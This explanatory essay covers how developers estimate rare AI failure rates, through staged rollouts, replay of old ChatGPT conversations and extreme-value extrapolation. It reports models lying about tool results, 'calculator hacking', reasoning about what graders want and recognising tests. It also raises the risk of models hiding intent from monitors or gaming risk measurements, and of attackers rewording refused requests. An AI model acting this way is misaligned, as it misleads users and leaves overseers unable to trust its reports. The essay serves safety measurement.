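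Growth also shortens the time a record supports. Suppose a carmaker's record supports five times as much future driving as it has already logged. If the number of cars stays fixed, one clean year supports the next five. If the fleet grows from nothing at a steady rate, one clean year supports only about the next 1.45 years, because the larger fleet does that driving sooner. In another example, quadrupling production after five years shortens the supported period from 7.2 years to 4.5.

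The theorem can support a fast release of a new model on a chat service. A developer could give the model to 1% of users on the first day and again on the second, then double the share each day until everyone has it on the ninth. On the first day, the developer has only its starting confidence to rely on. From the second day on, no day's use is larger than all the use before it, so with 82% starting confidence, each of those days has at least a 95% chance of passing without a mishap, provided that every earlier day was clean.

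The schedule works only if the developer learns of a mishap before the next doubling. OpenAI may have taken up to 55 days to find the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. A developer that waited 55 days after each of the eight steps would need more than 14 months to reach all its users, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

The model and the kind of use must also stay the same from stage to stage. Anthropic's first outside users of Mythos Preview were cybersecurity partners, whose requests differ from the general public's. If a developer retrains the model between stages, the count starts again unless the developer can argue that the retrained model is no worse.

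It is also hard to justify a claim that a system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be very confident of that for a car meant for all public roads. They suggest that a very low failure probability can be used in place of zero over a short period, as long as the expected number of mishaps is tiny. For a month of 3 billion messages a day, keeping the expected number at 0.01 means a failure probability of about one in ten trillion per message. The developer would need to be 82% confident of that before releasing the model to anyone, and testing can't justify such confidence. Showing that the model lacks the skill or the access to cause the catastrophe in question could justify it.

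### What an appeal to track record has to include

OpenAI calls releasing models in stages and learning from each "iterative deployment". As a way to limit the damage from a bad model, it closely matches Bishop and colleagues' approach. Using it to argue that the next, larger step is safe requires a starting confidence, and the developer has to say where that confidence came from.

Risk reports are a natural place to address whether a record carries over to a new model or to wider use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic published such a report in February 2026. The laws leave developers much discretion over what the reports contain. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a developer begins to use a substantially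 more capable model internally, and they recommend including logs of observed misbehavior as part of the evidence about the model's motives.

Suppose a report argued that a model was safe for a year of internal use because the first six weeks had passed without a serious incident. The year is almost nine times as long as the record. To be 95% confident of a year without a serious incident, the company would have needed to be about 93% confident before the six weeks began, so most of the argument would have to justify that earlier confidence. If use by staff grew during the year, or the model gained access to more of the company's systems, the six weeks would be even weaker evidence.

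If the report relied instead on the clean records of earlier models, it would need Littlewood and colleagues' two beliefs about how safe the earlier models were and how likely the new one is to be no worse. A company could publish both numbers with its reasons. Outsiders could then check them against later events, for example by counting how often a model the company had called no worse than its predecessor turned out to be worse.

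## What developers can measure from real traffic

OpenAI has begun to forecast how often a new model will fail in ordinary ways. Before release, OpenAI has the model write new replies in old ChatGPT conversations, counts how often the model misbehaves, and later compares that count with real use. This works because the failures are common enough to turn up in a few hundred thousand replies and another model can usually recognize them by reading the conversation.

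### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
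4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior, freeze it, and have a grader model count the cases. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If someone's eighth message to GPT-5.2 asked for a summary of a web page, the replay gives GPT-5.4 all eight messages and GPT-5.2's first seven replies, and GPT-5.4 writes only the eighth reply. The developer gets a realistic operational profile without guessing at it, and no user sees the new model's mistakes. However, the replay doesn't test the new model on conversations that contain its own earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but it didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

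The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's older tests use "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the challenging prompts for that category, about 60 times its rate in real use.

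The tests might still show whether a problem is getting better or worse, so Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on the 13 cases in which a kind of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). The sample is small, and three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where every model scored 0.0% and the tests therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Across all 20 categories, including those the challenging prompts don't cover, simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

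The forecast rates were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical miss would be a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were around a factor of ten or more.

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show both the strengths and the weaknesses:

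| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

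The method's best result is its forecast of how often models lie about tools. That rate tripled between the two models, and OpenAI could have known about the increase before release.

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before that model's release. They know of no other new kind of misbehavior in the period, so this one case is weak evidence that the audit would catch the next. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate.

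To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay setup. The setup accounted for most of the largest errors. They suspect the cause was a sampling system that differed from the live one, which they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The next few releases will show whether they are right.

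A forecaster could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation did not beat this assumption overall. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a result at least as favorable to simulation would arise about 66% of the time if neither method were better. Its errors on made-up facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on lying about tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and the 54% but not this comparison, which matters because assuming no change requires no simulation.

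Simulation did better on larger changes, where it was most needed. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. A developer can't sort the categories this way before release, because the real rates aren't known yet. When the simulation predicts a large change, the developer has to decide whether to believe it, and believing the prediction for calculator hacking would have been a mistake.

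Williams and colleagues report that they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the method after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of those rates, but not all of them came before release. The team later found two mistakes in the figures for the competing methods. After correction, the simulation beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories instead of eight.

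The comparison can't show whether the graders are right, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half the lies, the forecast and the real rate are both half what they should be, and they still match. Graders often spot deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow or learn to hide their intent.

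### What replay can and can't reach

Replay largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each one as a test or as real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of the standard tests. Standard tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mainly schoolwork and people trying out what the model could do. Reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want, appeared in about 0.1% of both real and replayed conversations but in up to 76% of runs on standard tests.

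Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation, and an unreleased model could delete real files. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions with a second model simulating the tools. That model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the second model lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

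The main sample covers only conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the Codex coding agent, conversations with attached files, and everything that customers' own programs send to the models. A hospital that had built a triage tool on GPT-5.4 would therefore contribute nothing to the measured rates, and could learn little from them about its own patients.

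Outsiders can make similar forecasts from public conversations, though less accurately. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they identified the better of two models 64% of the time. For dishonesty and similar categories, the error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the graders couldn't see the models' private reasoning, as outsiders usually can't, though that difference could be chance. An independent auditor could use WildChat to compare models from several companies, but so far the forecasts can be checked against real rates only for OpenAI's models.

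OpenAI says replay also can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would appear only once, on average, in a sample of 200,000 replies. At 3 billion messages a day, it would happen 15,000 times a day.

The detection limit is higher for misbehavior that nobody has thought to track. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehavior only if they occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times. A slightly rarer kind could occur about 80,000 times a day without the audit reliably detecting it.

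### Counting people in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency. City AM's *ChatGPT* reports that about 0.07% of weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Although such cases are rare, a random sample of a million users would include about 700 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7% of its true value if the classifier makes no mistakes.

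The classifier's mistakes are the larger problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* notes that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one healthy user in 2,000. Among 800 million users, it would raise 400,000 false alarms, and only 160,000 of the 560,000 flagged users would be in crisis. If it instead raises no false alarms but misses half of the real cases, the true number is over 1.1 million. Having clinicians check a sample of the classifier's decisions would narrow this range, but collecting more traffic would not.

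These estimates count people in crisis, but a safety claim depends on how often the model responded badly to them. Published figures can roughly illustrate how a developer could calculate this. In the October estimates, about 50 of every 100,000 messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. If both rates applied to the same traffic, about 7% of the messages showing those signs would have received an unsafe reply. The figures come from different months, models and samples, so the real share could be several times higher or lower. OpenAI has the data to calculate it properly, which would give a failure rate for a high-stakes situation, measured in real use.

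A developer can also search its traffic for rare conversations and grade those. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth examining. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of traffic and that 1% contains 90% of the failures. Each conversation the developer grades is then 90 times as likely to contain a failure as one picked at random, and the floor drops from one in 200,000 to about one in 18 million. But this depends on knowing that the classifier catches 90% of failures, and the developer can't be very confident of that when it has only a handful of examples of a rare failure.

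### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), based on work done mainly at Anthropic, measures the probability that a model fails on each test query instead of recording a single answer. A developer can then see how close the model came to failing even when it never failed, and how much closer it gets as the number of queries grows.

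They first convert each query's failure probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. The method then relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of largest values, under which the highest scores in many kinds of data follow a pattern known as a Gumbel tail. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores its logarithm is close to a straight line:

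ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one for which S equals 1/n, and solving for it gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this formula with the wrong sign in front of b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version. The probability for a score Q is exp(−exp(−Q)).

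Every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by the same amount, which means the exponent of the failure probability shrinks by the same proportion each time. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method predicts that it will shrink by a third again at 10,000 queries, and again at 100,000.

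| Number of queries | Highest failure probability of any one query | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this example, the developer would probably have seen no failures in 1,000 queries, but it should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that makes the model fail about once in every 60 attempts.

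Jones and colleagues tested whether they could use a small sample of queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response in a much larger set. They had a version of Claude that doesn't refuse write 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and calculated how likely each query was to draw one particular harmful sentence from the model under test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

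Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. These misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probabilities themselves was under 0.02. Estimates that are too low are the worse mistake for safety, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve.

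The probability of one exact sentence is only a proxy for the probability of harm, because a model can give away the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled full answers and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

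The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. A real attacker who gets a refusal tries another wording, and a small change can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million tries, but did so 19% of the time after a rewording that kept the meaning.

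The other difficulty is scale, because Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, and going from 900 queries to a day of ChatGPT's traffic would take more than six. But for a dangerous request, the relevant traffic is only the messages that make that request. If one message in ten million asked for help with a weapon, ChatGPT would take 300 days to receive 90,000 of them, the scale that Jones and colleagues tested. For that kind of failure the number of queries is manageable, and the harder question is whether queries written by Claude resemble those that real attackers write.

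### Later tests of the extrapolation

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat messages from real people that had been marked as toxic. They estimated how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050, only eight times as large.

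They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the data, which isn't true of every distribution, and that the test set contains every kind of query that will matter. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million causes a model to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of them, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. If ordinary prompts give no hint of how the model treats the rare kind, no method can predict the result from ordinary prompts alone.

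Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model instead, so that its worst failures fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by about three on the toxic prompts. They caution that a model might learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by delaying the bad part of a reply, so a developer should also check it with measurements not used in training.

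Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given input with fewer samples. They adjust the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which would otherwise take ten to twenty times as many.

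They also found that a single test can miss many harmful answers. When they asked once and took the model's most probable reply, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Their estimates predicted the worst case among unseen rewordings well, but the unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set, so this was a much easier extrapolation than the one Jones and colleagues attempted.

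Angell and colleagues' method needs access to a model's weights, which for most commercial models only the developer has. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the weights. It estimated the rates of behaviors such as runaway long answers, down to about one in 10,000, using 1,900 evaluated answers for GPT-5.4 and 3,700 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one event at that rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another estimator and proposes using its results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

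### Which frequencies a developer can measure

The table compares these methods using ChatGPT's 3 billion messages a day as the traffic. The third column shows the number of randomly chosen replies a developer would have to grade to expect ten failures, enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Failures a day | Replies to grade for ten failures | What a developer can do |
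|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million | 10,000 | Measure it before release by replay |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | Measure it before release by replay |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | Measure it roughly, close to the floor of replay |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,000 | 10 million | Extrapolate, or measure it with a classifier that finds likely cases |
| 1 in 10 million | 300 | 100 million | Extrapolate, or measure it with a very good classifier |
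| 1 in 100 million | 30 | 1 billion | Extrapolate, at the limit of what anyone has tested |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 | 10 billion | Neither |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 every three days | 100 billion | Neither |

GPT-5.4 produces disallowed sexual content in about one in 900 replies, which puts that failure near the top row. Its unsafe replies about self-harm, at one in 27,000, fall between the second and third rows. The boundary for extrapolation assumes that the developer scores 100,000 real conversations and extends the line by three orders of magnitude. It also assumes that those conversations include every kind of query that could cause the failure, which becomes less likely with each row.

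A service with 3 billion messages a day would produce failures even at the rates in the last two rows, but they would be hard to count because false alarms would far outnumber them. At the lowest rate in the table, there would be about 110 failures a year, and a classifier that wrongly flags one reply in 100,000 would raise 100,000 false alarms for each one.
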